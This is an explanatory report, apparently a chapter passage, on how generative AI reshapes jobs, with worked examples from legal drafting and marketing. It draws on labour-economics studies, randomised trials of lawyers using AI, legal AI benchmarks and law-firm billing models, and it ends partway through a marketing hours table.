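Garicano's evidence comes from comparing occupations. Online booking took over the searching and ticketing that travel agents used to do, and their employment is now more than 60% below its peak in the dot-com boom. Those who stayed moved to planning expensive trips, and average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025. American government forecasters expect the number of accountants, who interpret tax law for particular clients and sign audits, to grow by 5% through 2034, and the number of bookkeeping and accounting clerks to fall by 6%.

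These examples fit the theory, but Garicano classified the bundles after seeing which jobs had survived. A proper test would measure, before AI arrives, how costly each job is to split, and then track what happens to it. The higher earnings at travel agencies may also reflect lower-paid agents leaving rather than anyone getting a raise.

### Whether the remaining work still needs an expert

A job can survive intact and still lose its value. Accounting clerks are Garicano's example of a weak bundle, but also the best-known example of a job whose pay rose after automation. Autor and Thompson explain that a worker must be able to do every task left in a job, so the effect of automation depends on whether it removes the harder or the easier tasks. If it removes the easier ones, the remaining work takes more expertise, so pay rises but fewer people qualify. If it removes the harder ones, more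 people can do the job, so employment rises and pay falls.

To test this, Autor and Thompson compared American government descriptions of jobs from 1977 and 2018. They used software to match tasks with similar meanings, even when the wording differed, and identify which tasks each of 303 occupations had lost, kept or gained. They measured how much expertise a task required by how rare and specialised the words in its description were. The word "conduit", for example, suggests an electrician's knowledge.

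This measure is clever but crude. Managers score too low because their tasks have vague descriptions such as "prepare plans". Dental assistants score far above electricians but earned about 40% less. Comparing each occupation with its own past should reduce these distortions, since a vague description is probably vague in both years.

Between 1980 and 2018, a rise of one standard deviation in an occupation's expertise predicted an 18% rise in pay, according to the working-paper version. Few occupations changed that much. Each decade, a more typical shift of a tenth of a standard deviation went with a pay rise of just under 2%. Losing easy tasks and gaining hard ones both went with higher pay and lower employment, while simply having more tasks went with higher pay and higher employment.

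Accounting clerks, who kept the harder tasks, and inventory clerks, who kept the easier ones, show the contrast most clearly.

| | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | $13.07 | $18.17 | 1.62 million | 1.11 million |
| Inventory clerks | $14.30 | $12.43 | 0.54 million | 1.48 million |

Autor and Thompson also predicted each occupation's change in expertise from the routine tasks it had in 1977, before computers were cheap. Inflation-adjusted pay rose where they predicted a gain in expertise and fell where they predicted a loss, which suggests that automation was at least part of the cause.

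This is the best long-run evidence on whether a skill keeps its value, but it does not follow individual workers. Autor and Thompson therefore couldn't tell how much of the change came from existing workers earning more or less and how much from different people entering the job. They also concede that the number of accounting clerks may have fallen because firms didn't need more bookkeeping, rather than because too few people were qualified.

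Autor and Thompson found that occupations losing expertise tended to grow, but a later study partly conflicts with this. According to Lund and colleagues, Klein Teeselink and Carey studied hundreds of millions of job postings in 39 countries and found that only automation that lowered expertise predicted stagnant wages and job losses. This result is uncertain because it covers only 39 countries, but it suggests that people whose skill loses value cannot count on more jobs to make up for it.

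### Which workers gain

Autor and Thompson rank everyone on a single scale of expertise. In Freund and Mann's (2025) model, from *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, each worker instead has a separate skill level for each kind of task, so two people with the same job title can fare differently. If AI takes over document processing, a lawyer who excelled at it loses, while a colleague who is better with clients gains.

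In a simplified version, a lawyer's pay depends on the average of two skills, weighted by the time each takes. One lawyer scores 10 for documents and 6 for clients, and another scores 6 and 10. If the job is half documents and half clients, both average 8. If AI cuts documents to a fifth of the job, the first lawyer's average falls to 6.8 and the second's rises to 9.2, though neither lawyer's skills have changed.

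Freund and Mann estimated workers' skills from wages and job changes in an American survey that began in 1979. If someone has worked as a software engineer, who mainly codes, and as an economist, who codes and writes, comparing the two wages helps indicate how well that person writes. Freund and Mann grouped about 19,000 tasks into 38 kinds and had a language model estimate how much time workers in each occupation spend on each kind. Workers spend more than half their time on a single kind in only 2% of occupations, so most jobs include other work for people to move into.

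They then projected what would happen if AI automated the tasks most exposed to it. In the projection, the people in office and administrative jobs who were best at processing information left for other work and lost pay. Those who were better at dealing with customers or coordinating stayed and gained. The biggest gains went to newcomers whose weakness at processing information had kept them out. Average pay in the most exposed jobs rose, which would hide the losses of those who had left.

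These are projections, and the 2025 model holds the price of each occupation's output fixed. If AI makes contracts much cheaper, even the lawyer who is good with clients might earn less. Another version of Freund and Mann's model allows for such effects across the economy.

### When careful work stops paying

These models describe who does which tasks and assume that people do them carefully. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026) drop that assumption in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*. They argue that AI makes acceptable work much easier to produce but excellent work only a little easier. That can lead a firm to replace good jobs, which pay for care and judgement, with bad jobs, which pay less and require only satisfactory work.

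Suppose a report is worth 200 to a firm if it is good and nothing if it is bad. A careful worker always writes a good one, and a careless worker does so three times out of four. Working carefully takes effort the worker values at 50, and working carelessly takes effort valued at 35. The firm can't see how hard anyone works, so it pays only for good reports. It has to pay 60 to get careful work, because at that price a careful worker gains 10 after effort and a careless one gains no more on average.

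Now AI cuts the cost of careless work to 25 and of careful work to 45. At a price of 60, a careless worker comes out 20 ahead on average, and a careful one 15 ahead. The firm would have to pay 80 to make care worthwhile, which would leave it a profit of 120 per report. It makes 125 if it pays an average of 25 and accepts that a quarter of the reports will be bad. Before AI, the firm made 140 and the worker came out 10 ahead. The worker now breaks even, so the firm and the worker are both worse off even though AI made both careless and careful work easier.

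Neither side can easily prevent this. At the old price, a worker who adopts AI gains 20 instead of 10, so workers will adopt it if the firm can't stop them. Fahn and colleagues also show that when good jobs become less profitable, firms may advertise fewer vacancies. Workers then have fewer alternatives, which makes it easier for firms to offer bad jobs and may reduce employment.

This is also theory, and how much it matters depends on how well a firm can observe care and how much a careless worker stands to lose. A lawyer who files an invented case can be fined or professionally disciplined, which is a strong reason to be careful whatever the firm pays, while a copywriter who writes dull product pages faces no such penalty. Requiring checkers to record the page they consulted for each citation also helps, because it lets the firm see some of the care they took.

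### Two tests on two jobs

Whether a job survives, and how many people have it, depends partly on whether the firm can cheaply separate the tasks AI does from the rest. Pay and who can do the work depend partly on whether those tasks required more or less expertise than the remaining ones.

A contracts associate might write first drafts to a playbook, collect facts from the client, track versions and answer the other side's minor comments, while a partner decides the client's position and conducts the main negotiation. AI now writes the first drafts. The associate's tasks form a fairly strong bundle, because whoever answers the comments needs to know why each clause says what it does, and explaining that to somebody else takes time. But drafting was the associate's hardest task. A good paralegal could probably do most of the rest, so the job survives but requires less skill, and its pay is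 likely to fall.

A junior copywriter at a small cosmetics company might write headlines and product descriptions, read customers' complaints and decide what each page should emphasise. The bundle is weak because the copywriter can put the brief in writing, and the company can test the headlines on customers without knowing who wrote them. If AI takes over the writing, the company may therefore need fewer copywriters. But working out that customers return the cream because they expected a scent is arguably harder than writing the fiftieth headline, so the copywriters who remain do more expert work and may be better paid, much like the travel agents.

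| | Is AI's part hard to separate? | Is the remaining work more expert? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts associate | Yes | No | The job survives, but needs less skill and pays less |
| Junior copywriter | No | Yes | Fewer jobs, but more skilled |

Both answers depend on how the employer divides the work. If the partner lets the associate negotiate, the remaining work becomes more expert and the associate's prospects are good on both counts. If a senior marketer already decides what each page should emphasise, the junior copywriter is left uploading files and has poor prospects on both. In an earlier version of the bundling paper, Gans noted that a skill that did not affect the old wage can become the main part of the new one, depending on whether firms combine the surviving tasks or split them between specialists.

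Garicano is more pessimistic about beginners in both professions. According to Coy, he groups a junior lawyer who drafts a routine clause with writers, whose output is clean and easy to verify and whose work AI can already do alone. The junior lawyer's other tasks offer hope only if they are worth a lawyer's salary.

### What employers have done so far

There is little direct evidence of how employers redraw jobs. *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026) provides the most detailed, from a study by MIT researchers of more than twenty companies in healthcare, retail, finance and manufacturing. They interviewed managers, technical staff and workers about early uses of generative AI. Where companies used the tools, workers moved from carrying out a process to supervising it. Some customer service staff, for example, now monitor conversations between customers and a bot.

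Supervising machines can be a good job or a bad one. Armstrong and Shah contrast operators in nuclear power and aerospace, whose work is usually interesting and well paid, with factory machine operators, who often earn less and whose jobs are harder to fill. AI is producing a similar range of jobs, from tedious review of generated text to skilled troubleshooting.

Some companies used AI to predict what other specialists would say, so that workers didn't have to consult them. Others used it to help beginners perform like more experienced workers. The first use can combine several specialists' tasks in one job, and the second can lower the expertise a job requires. But some applications required as much knowledge of the field as before, or more, and the researchers found no consistent effect on skill requirements. They conclude that employers have a good deal of discretion. That fits the associate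 and the copywriter, whose prospects depend on which tasks their employer leaves them. Since the companies were mostly large and still experimenting, the study is better evidence of the range of possible jobs than of how common each kind will be.

Workers are also taking on tasks from other occupations without waiting for employers to reassign them. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) cites an OpenAI finding that, among work-related ChatGPT messages involving an occupation-specific task, 43.5% involve a task that traditionally belongs to an occupation other than the user's. For example, a marketer might ask ChatGPT what an indemnity clause means.

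This figure leaves out work messages that OpenAI did not assign to any occupation's tasks, and it counts messages rather than hours. It also doesn't distinguish asking about a contract from being responsible for one. There is no comparable figure for the years before ChatGPT, when the marketer might have searched the web or asked a colleague. Still, it shows that people readily use AI to attempt other occupations' work, as one would expect if AI makes that work easier to take on.

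Firmer evidence would show employers themselves combining tasks in new ways. Chin and colleagues find unusual combinations of tasks in freelance projects that involve AI. For ordinary jobs, *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026) draws on Chinese job advertisements. Between late 2023 and early 2026, the two largest platforms carried more advertisements that combined technical work with coordination, documentation or safety duties. For example, software troubleshooting increasingly appeared beside administrative coordination and reporting. The researchers warn that this is not evidence of redesigned jobs, because employers use much the same phrases about coordination and reporting in all sorts of advertisements.

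## Legal drafting before and after AI

Software has made lawyers faster for half a century without changing much about who does what. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) point out in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that a searchable database shortens legal research, but a lawyer still needs the same skill to apply the cases it finds. Generative AI changes the division of labour more because it writes first drafts, which are much of what law firms hire associates (lawyers who are not yet partners) to produce.

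*Full Generative AI Rollout More Than Doubles at US Law Firms* (Blake, 2026) reports a survey by the ranking company Best Lawyers in which 28% of American firms with 20 or more lawyers said they had fully implemented generative AI across several practice areas, up from 11% a year earlier. Among firms with at least 150 lawyers, the share rose from 23% to 56%. A firm can report full implementation even if many of its lawyers rarely use the software, so the survey is better evidence of access than of changed work.

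### A contract from instruction to signature

The table breaks down the hours spent on the supply contract for refrigeration units. A partner runs the matter, an associate does most of the writing, and a paralegal (an assistant who is not a qualified lawyer) handles the paperwork. The hours are made up, but their total is in line with the 20 hours of a lawyer's time that *Parthenon Law* (Geng and Liu, 2026), a study of AI agents, allows for a complex matter.

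| Step | Hours before AI | Hours now |
|---|---|---|
| Take the client's instructions | Partner 1, associate 1 | Partner 1, associate 1 |
| Find a precedent and write the first draft | Associate 6 | Associate 2, AI drafts |
| Review the draft | Partner 1.5 | Partner 1.5 |
| Answer the buyer's changes | Associate 4 | Associate 2, AI proposes replies |
| Negotiate the open points | Partner 2, associate 2 | Partner 2, associate 2 |
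| Check the final version and collect signatures | Associate 1, paralegal 2 | Associate 1, paralegal 1 |
| Total | 20.5 | 13.5 |

Before AI, the associate spent most of a day finding the firm's last similar contract and adapting it. Now the associate writes a prompt like the one for the liability clause, attaches the playbook and has a draft within minutes. The work now takes two hours, which the associate spends instructing the AI and comparing the draft with the playbook and the agreed terms. When the supermarket's lawyers send back their changes, AI sorts them by clause, marks those the playbook covers and suggests replies, and the associate decides which replies to send.

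The partner's work hardly changes. The partner still has to learn that the client would rather lose a week than give way on the liability cap, read the draft with that in mind and argue the point on a call. Associate time falls from 14 hours to 8 while partner time stays at 4.5, so the partner's share of their combined hours rises from about 24% to 36%.

### A court brief from instruction to signature

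Suppose a former employee sues a company in an American federal court, and the company's lawyers write a brief asking the judge to dismiss the case. The hours in this example are also made up.

| Step | Hours before AI | Hours now |
|---|---|---|
| Read the complaint and choose the arguments | Partner 2, associate 3 | Partner 2, associate 2 |
| Find and read the law | Associate 12 | Associate 7 |
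| Write the first draft | Associate 10 | Associate 4 |
| Check citations and look for missing cases | Paralegal 3 | Paralegal 3, associate 3 |
| Edit the brief | Partner 4 | Partner 4 |
| Get the client's approval, sign and file | Partner 1, paralegal 1 | Partner 1, paralegal 1 |
| Total | 36 | 27 |

AI saves 25% of the time on the brief, compared with 34% on the contract, because checking the brief takes twice as long as before. An associate who wrote a brief by hand had already read the cases in it, so a paralegal could finish the checking by comparing page numbers and quotations. When AI finds the cases, the associate has to read them afterwards and consider what the AI missed. If the associate has to repeat all 12 hours of research to find omissions, the saving shrinks to 11% and the verification-value paradox nearly applies.

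Contracts and briefs also differ in who signs them. The two companies sign a contract, but a lawyer signs a brief and answers to the judge for its contents. A firm that wants to check work less before sending it out will therefore find it easier to start with low-value contracts.

### One firm with associates and one without

Ropes & Gray, a large American law firm, has kept its associates but is changing how they spend their first year. In 2025 it began letting first-year associates count about 400 hours of AI training and practice towards their annual target of 1,900 billable hours (hours charged to clients). If the firm could otherwise have billed that time at $500 an hour, it is giving up $200,000 per associate, which it would be unlikely to do if it expected to manage without junior lawyers.

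In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, authorised Garfield.Law, a firm with no associates that provides its services through AI. The firm's software helps small businesses recover unpaid debts, from the first reminder letter to the documents for a hearing in the small claims court. The regulator required that clients approve each step, and the system does not propose case law because it might invent cases. Named solicitors remain accountable for the work.

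These firms barely compete, because a lawyer who charges hundreds of pounds an hour cannot sensibly chase a debt of £800. Garfield mostly does work that businesses used to do themselves or give up on. American firms would find it harder to copy Garfield with investors' money. In *From up or out to up and out*, published by the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession, Anthea Roberts and David Wilkins note that the American Bar Association's Rule 5.4 prevents people who aren't lawyers from owning law firms.

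Other firms are keeping associates but hiring fewer beginners. Michele DeStefano interviewed 50 senior lawyers, legal operations staff and executives for *How Lawyers Can Add Value in the Age of AI* (2026), published in Harvard's The Practice. One global firm in the study had cut its intern class from 1,000 to 500. A partner at a midsize New York firm told DeStefano that AI could not do a partner's job but could do parts of a junior associate's.

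### What the trials measured

The hours in the two tables are guesses, but randomised trials have timed people on similar work. In the summer of 2023, Choi and colleagues had 60 law students at the University of Minnesota each complete four typical junior lawyer's tasks. The researchers randomly assigned the students to work with or without GPT-4, gave them several hours of training and graded the results without knowing who had used AI.

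| Task | Change in quality with GPT-4 (4-point scale) | Change in time |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | +0.17 | −24.1% |
| Contract | +0.24 | −32.1% |
| Section of an employee handbook | +0.07 | −21.1% |
| Client memo | −0.07 | −11.8% |

GPT-4 mainly made the students faster. It helped most with the contract, in both speed and quality, and least with the memo, which depends most on legal analysis. Where it improved quality, weaker students benefited most, but it saved fast and slow students about the same amount of time.

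GPT-4 is now several generations old, and so are the tools in the next large trial. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2026), Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues gave 127 law students at Minnesota and Michigan six assignments, including persuasive letters, the analysis of a complaint and a non-disclosure agreement. For each assignment, a student used no AI, OpenAI's o1-preview or Vincent AI. o1-preview was an early reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. Vincent AI was a legal product that looks up real sources before it writes. LawNext's *Another new study of legal AI shows some models can significantly improve* (2025) gives the results for each tool from the working paper.

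| Result compared with no AI | Vincent AI | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, in the four assignments that improved | 8% to 15% better | 10% to 28% better |
| Time, in the five assignments that got faster | 14% to 37% less | 12% to 28% less |
| Invented material, all assignments | 3 instances | 11 instances |

The o1-preview model deepened the legal analysis in three assignments, which GPT-4 had not done, but its use also led to more invented material. According to the working-paper version of *AI-Powered Lawyering*, the work of students using Vincent contained about as much invented material as the work of students with no AI. The published article reports productivity gains of 50% to 130% in five of the six assignments. The time figures are a safer guide for planning a firm's workload. A 37% cut in time lets a lawyer do 59% more work in the same hours, and any productivity gain above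 that has to come from better quality.

Neither tool improved the non-disclosure agreement, the only transactional document in the trial. AI may still help with contracts, since GPT-4 helped students with one three years ago, and a short, standard agreement may leave little to improve. The evidence on accuracy was mixed. The clearest gain came when o1-preview users analysed a complaint that the researchers had given them, so all the facts they needed were in one document. This suggests that analysing the complaint is a good place to start using AI on a brief, and that using it to find the law is riskier.

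The students worked alone, with no client, opponent or supervising partner. Two law firms and the two universities funded the trial, and OpenAI and vLex, the company behind Vincent, supplied their tools free. J.J. Prescott, one of the researchers, told Michigan Law Quadrangle (2025) that lawyers would still arrange transactions, resolve disputes and give advice, but that which uses of their time are valuable would change.

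A longer trial, reported in *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026), followed 133 practising patent lawyers at 11 American firms for three months. Under the registered plan, AEA RCT Registry's *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, associates would draft sections of patents and critique existing drafts, with and without AI, and repeat the tasks three months later. Independent attorneys scored the work without knowing who had used AI, according to Nordqvist (2026) in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*. AI raised the quality of drafts by 0.34 standard deviations after 10 days and 0.38 after 90. If scores follow a bell curve, that moves an average draft to about the 63rd and then the 65th percentile of those written without AI.

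This is better evidence than the student trials because the participants draft patents for a living and the gain lasted three months. However, only 91 of the 133 lawyers completed the study, and six of the seven authors are researchers at Google, which worked with the participating firms. The lawyers' ability to work without AI afterwards is a separate question, and experienced lawyers improved more than beginners.

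Courts have tested AI on a narrower task, reviewing requests for default judgments. A creditor can request one when someone sued over a debt doesn't respond, and court staff or judges have to check whether the paperwork justifies it. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which reviewers with a purpose-built assistant were faster and more accurate. The assistant highlighted passages and cited the documents it relied on. An earlier experiment with 206 law students, which the paper cites, found that highlights cut the time for reading complaints by 30% with no measured loss of quality. Summaries alone saved no time and did not improve the work. Pointing lawyers to the relevant text seems to help them more than summarising it.

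All these trials compare people who have AI with people who don't, so they can't show how much a lawyer adds to what the AI could do alone. Law360's *Tech In-House Attys Say AI Rivals Humans At Writing Patents* reports on a conference where current and former in-house lawyers from Google and Meta said that experienced attorneys in blind tests often prefer patents drafted by AI to those drafted by people. Google and Meta have an interest in that conclusion, but the claim is still a reason not to assume that a lawyer's edits always improve an AI draft.

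### Most of the criteria, a quarter of the tasks

Tests of AI agents working alone show weaker results. The Legal Agent Benchmark, from Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, gives an agent the files of a matter and grades the documents it produces against a list of criteria. An agent fully passes a task only if its work meets every criterion. When the testing company Vals AI ran the benchmark in October 2026, the best model fully passed about 25% of tasks, up from about 7% for the best model in May.

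These figures appear in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026). All three authors work for micro1, which produces legal AI benchmarks and therefore has an interest in showing that such tests matter, but micro1 did not produce Harvey's benchmark or the Vals AI test. On micro1's own benchmarks, the best model satisfied 58% of lawyers' weighted criteria for contract review, and no model completed a long legal matter in full.

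A separate run of Harvey's benchmark covered 1,251 matters in 24 practice areas, and the best model without extra software met about 83% of the individual criteria. This is compatible with the much lower figure of 25%, because a model passes a task only if it meets every criterion. If a task has ten criteria and the model meets each one 83% of the time, independently of the others, it meets all ten only 16% of the time. To pass nine out of ten such tasks, it would have to meet each criterion about 99% of the time.

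An associate who knows the field can take a contract that meets nine of ten requirements, then find and add the missing one. This changes the associate's job without removing it, and the 83% is the better guide to how much work AI saves. A firm that wants to send the contract straight to the client, which would remove the associate's job, needs all ten requirements met, so the 25% is the better guide to whether it can.

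Geng and Liu set the benchmark's human standard at 100%, meaning that every material fact, deadline and number survives review, but they did not measure lawyers against it. A tired associate would also miss some criteria. The rise from 7% to 25% in five months matters as much as the score itself, and a staffing plan based on the May result would already be out of date.

*Parthenon Law* also estimates that a litigation matter takes a lawyer 10 hours at $349 an hour, or $3,490, while the AI takes 620 seconds and costs 78 cents, not counting review. The AI satisfied 88.4% of the criteria in that area. If a lawyer then spends four hours checking the work, the matter costs $1,397, of which the AI accounts for less than a tenth of 1%. Cutting the review to two hours would nearly halve the client's bill, whereas cheaper AI would barely change it.

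### Hourly billing and the associate pyramid

Whether a firm wants to save those hours depends on how it charges. If it bills the supply contract at $900 an hour for the partner, $500 for the associate and $200 for the paralegal, it earns $11,450 under the old workflow and $8,250 under the new one. The client gets the whole saving, and the firm would need 39% more contracts to bring in the same fees. A fixed fee of $10,000 would split the $3,200 saving. The client would pay $1,450 less than before, and the firm would earn $1,750 more than it could by billing the shorter hours.

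The firm's structure also depends on these hours. Roberts and Wilkins describe a pyramid in which many juniors do high-volume work and the revenue from it supports a few partners at the top. Associates either earn promotion or leave, a system lawyers call "up or out". In the contract example, associates used to work 3.1 hours for each partner hour and now work 1.8. A partner who spends 1,800 hours a year on such contracts can run 400 of them, which used to occupy about three associates and now occupy fewer than two.

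Partner review limits how many contracts the firm can handle. If the firm cuts the partner's time per contract from 4.5 hours to 3, the same partner can handle 600 contracts. If it also finds clients for the 200 additional contracts, the work takes 4,800 associate hours. That is more than the 3,200 with unchanged partner time but fewer than the original 5,600, so the firm still employs fewer associates per partner than before.

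Roberts and Wilkins think the lawyers who remain will move "up and out", towards judgement and into neighbouring fields such as regulation and strategy. They add that this might be "what every disrupted profession tells itself". Demand for lawyers who can work across fields existed before AI, and Eversheds, an international firm, set up a consulting arm to meet it. But accounting firms and clients' own legal departments are competing for the same work, so there may not be enough senior work for everyone whose junior work is automated.

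Zhang and colleagues report that revenue at the Am Law 100, the hundred American law firms with the highest revenue, grew by 13% in 2025. Billable hours rose by 0.1% at the 50 of those firms for which they had data. Hourly rates rose by about 9%. Hours at large firms as a whole grew by 1.9%, and midsize firms reported growth of about 5% in the second half of the year.

Firms may be charging more for the same work, or their mix of work may have changed. For example, a hypothetical firm bills 100 hours of complex work at $1,200 an hour and 100 hours of routine work at $800 an hour, for $200,000 in total. If clients move 50 of the routine hours to a cheaper firm and the original firm replaces them with complex work, it still bills 200 hours but earns $220,000, which is 10% more, without raising its prices. Zhang and colleagues cannot separate the two explanations, and their revenue figures also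 include fixed fees and offices abroad, which their figures for hours leave out.

Flat hours don't show whether AI is saving lawyers time. Lawyers may be finishing matters faster and taking on more of them, or they may not be saving much time at all. Thomson Reuters' *AI makes lawyers work more not less* urges firms that expected AI to reduce associates' hours to check whether it has, since associates may be filling the freed time with more work. An associate with a target of 1,900 billable hours has good reason to do that.

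### When the client forbids AI

A firm can use AI only where its clients allow it. Many set conditions in the written guidelines they give outside lawyers, and firms may need consent before they put confidential documents into an AI tool. The model in Zhang and colleagues treats this as a simple comparison. A client expects a benefit b from letting the firm use AI on a matter worth v, and fears a loss of ρ × v, where ρ is the expected damage from errors or leaks as a share of the matter's value. The client allows AI when

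v ≤ b / ρ

A client who expects to save $3,000 and fears losing 0.1% of a matter's value would allow AI on matters worth up to $3 million. By that rule, the refrigeration contract probably qualifies and the sale of the whole company does not. The most expensive firms handle more matters like the sale, so AI can save them money on less of their work.

The restriction could also push up prices. In the model, clients are less sensitive to price on matters where they forbid AI than on matters where they allow it. Suppose an expensive firm loses 0.2% of its restricted work and 0.5% of its flexible work for each $1 rise in its hourly rate. If it has equal amounts of each, it loses 0.35% on average, and its most profitable markup over cost is 1 / 0.0035, or $286 an hour. Then a cheaper firm starts using AI and takes much of the flexible work, leaving the expensive firm with a mix that is only a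 quarter flexible. The average loss falls to 0.275%, so the expensive firm's most profitable markup rises to $364 an hour, even though it has less work.

This explains how legal expertise can get cheaper while lawyers charge more, but the model assumes the difference in price sensitivity and holds the cheaper firm's fee fixed. If the expensive firm also adopts AI, its costs fall and prices could rise or fall. Zhang and colleagues have no data on which clients forbid AI, and they present the link as a hypothesis to test.

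The firm-level evidence fits the theory loosely. Among 41 large firms, those that their associates placed in the top tier for AI integration earned $1.30 million per lawyer, while those in the bottom tier earned $1.61 million. The correlation is modest, and associates' opinions of their firm's technology are a rough measure. This result doesn't contradict the survey in which bigger firms had adopted AI more widely, because a firm can have many lawyers without earning much from each.

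### Work that clients take back

Clients can also keep the work in-house. In DeStefano's interviews, the chief legal officer of a large logistics company reported using AI to cut spending on outside lawyers by $1 million, and another company's chief financial officer expected legal spending to fall by 30%. Mary O'Carroll, who works on how legal departments run, reported in May 2026 that in-house teams increasingly use AI on each matter before deciding whether to call a law firm. One team told O'Carroll, "We get to 80 percent on our own", and it often did not call a firm.

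Employment figures don't show that generative AI has moved lawyers from law firms to in-house jobs. Zhang and colleagues used American census surveys to calculate the share of privately employed lawyers who work outside law firms. The share rose from 22.8% in 2010 to 28.7% in 2019, before generative AI, and was 29.0% in 2024. Industries that adopted AI faster did not hire more in-house lawyers.

The interviews and the figures can both be accurate. The figures stop in 2024, two years before the interviews. The 50 interviews were chosen for a study of how lawyers can add value, so they are not a sample of the whole market. More importantly, work can move in-house without lawyers moving with it. One chief legal officer told DeStefano that AI let the team take on more issues "without adding more people".

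Whether it pays to bring work in-house depends on volume. If an in-house team costs F a year to maintain plus c per contract, and a law firm charges p per contract, the company saves money by doing the work itself once it has more than

F / (p − c)

contracts a year. Suppose F is $100,000, c is $1,000 and p is $3,000. The threshold is 50, so a company that signs forty supply contracts a year should hire the firm. If AI cuts F to $60,000 and c to $500, the threshold drops to 24 and the company should do the work itself. But if the law firm also uses AI and lowers its price to $1,500, the threshold rises to 60 and the company should go back to the firm. AI makes both sides cheaper, so nobody can tell from its capabilities alone where the work will end up.

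Companies were also reorganising legal work long before ChatGPT. Tracey Yurko, a lawyer at the investment firm Bridgewater, built what Roberts and Wilkins call "virtual law firms", which cut costs by more than half. Patent and tax work, two areas where AI agents now do relatively well on Harvey's benchmark, was already shrinking at large firms by 2022, so AI did not start the decline.

Clients still hire law firms partly to have someone to blame. A security executive at a financial technology company told DeStefano that outside lawyers "take the liability instead of me". Several interviewees said that lawyers were becoming verifiers. But the demand for someone to blame, like liability rules, protects the partner who signs the work more than the associates who used to draft it.

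### Going to court without a lawyer

The largest measured change is among people who go to court without a lawyer. From 2005 to 2022, between 9.5% and 12.1% of civil cases in American federal courts, excluding prisoners' cases, had such a party. The share rose from 11.4% in the 2023 financial year to 14.5% in 2024 and 16.8% in 2025.

Other things changed in those years, so Zhang and colleagues compared these cases with prisoners' petitions in the same 89 court districts. Prisoners have little access to chatbots, and about nine in ten already represented themselves. A change in a court's fees or record-keeping should have affected both groups. From 2022 to 2025, self-representation rose by 6.6 percentage points relative to the prisoners' cases. Adjusting for the groups' slightly different trends before ChatGPT lowers the estimate to 5.7 points.

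Differences between types of case also point to AI as a cause. The share of plaintiffs without a lawyer rose from 26% to 38% in civil rights cases, which usually require a written account of what happened and why it was unlawful, but by only 2.5 percentage points in contract cases. In California's small claims courts, where people fill in a one-page form, filings did not rise. The comparison with prisoners has a weakness, though, because their share without a lawyer was already 90%, which left little room for an increase.

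It is less clear that lawyers lost these cases. In the model, AI brings new claims to court and also leads some people to go without a lawyer. In a made-up example, a lawyer costs $10,000 and wins 60% of the time. A person alone wins 30% of the time, and writing the papers is a burden equivalent to $3,000. Without AI, it makes sense to drop a claim worth less than $10,000, to go to court alone for one worth up to about $23,300, and to hire a lawyer above that. If AI cuts the burden to $1,000, going alone makes sense from about $3,300 to $30,000. Claims between about $3,300 and $10,000 are then new to the courts, and lawyers lose clients only on claims between about $23,300 and $30,000.

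Many of the cases appear to be new. Between 2022 and 2025, cases with a self-represented party grew by 86%, from 22,234 to 41,377. Cases where everyone had a lawyer grew by 21%, but remained 3% below their 2019 level. Household spending on legal services in 2025 was 12% above its 2010s trend, but most of that jump came in 2021, before ChatGPT.

Zhang and colleagues refer to evidence that courts dismiss complaints written with AI more often, so more filings don't mean more justice. A chatbot can now draft the complaint, but people can't rely on it to tell them whether the claim is worth bringing. A lawyer's advice on that question would have saved them the filing fee on a weak claim.

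### Which legal work AI restructures and which it replaces

AI is reorganising the drafting of contested court briefs and negotiated contracts of some value, but this work still needs a lawyer's skill. In the trials, people worked faster, and often better, with AI. In the benchmark, AI working alone left something out of most complex tasks, and finding what is missing takes legal knowledge. The work around the draft is also hard to automate, because it involves learning the client's real priorities in conversation and dealing with the other side's responses. Rising rates at the largest firms suggest that clients still pay heavily for this kind of skill, although AI's part in the rise is unknown.

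The associate's position is weaker. In the two examples, associate time falls by 43% for the contract and 36% for the brief, and the new workflow adds no other work to fill those hours. An associate has a better job than before if the firm finds more clients and lets the associate negotiate some of the extra contracts. If demand stays steady, AI reorganises the partner's work and replaces part of the associate's. At least one firm has begun to act on this, halving its intern class.

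AI looks most likely to replace lawyers where the work is standard, the sums are small and mistakes are easy to fix, as with confidentiality agreements on a company's own template. AI did not improve the confidentiality agreement in the student trial, but that hardly matters to a sales manager who needs an adequate one this afternoon and can get it from AI without calling a lawyer. Judging by O'Carroll's in-house teams, AI is also taking over the first look at routine questions. In small debts and small lawsuits, by contrast, AI often does work that no lawyer was doing.

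Commercial leases may be among the next documents to move to sample checking. In micro1's contract-review test, seven models met an average of 64% of the criteria on leases and 52% on intellectual property licences, perhaps because leases resemble one another more. Both scores are too low for a document to go out unread. But a landlord who signs hundreds of similar leases, and has a record of the AI's errors in each, could start checking only a sample long before anyone could safely do that with a one-off licence.

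## Marketing before and after AI

More people work on a marketing campaign than on a contract. To sell more face cream, a cosmetics company needs people to study the customers, write the advertisements, make the pictures, adapt both to each website and app, approve the result and work out whether the campaign paid for itself. AI can now help with each of these steps. How much time that saves depends on how the company passes work from one person to the next, because a campaign can be held up for days until someone replies.

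### One campaign from brief to results report

The hours in the table are made up, but the total before AI matches the 100 hours in *Our Marketing Transformation Is Now a Business School Case Study* (2026), the technology consultancy Publicis Sapient's account of its own marketing department. A compliance reviewer compares the claims with the approved list, and a media buyer pays for advertising space and runs the tests.

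| Step | Hours before AI | Hours now |
|---|---|---|
| Write the brief | Manager 4 | Manager 4 |
| Research customers and competitors | Analyst 18 | Analyst 5, AI sorts reviews and complaints |
| Write the copy | Copywriter 14 | Copywriter 5, AI drafts |
| Make the images | Designer 20 | Designer 12, AI produces options |
| Make a version for each channel | Copywriter 8, designer 10 | Copywriter 2, designer 2, AI rewrites and resizes |
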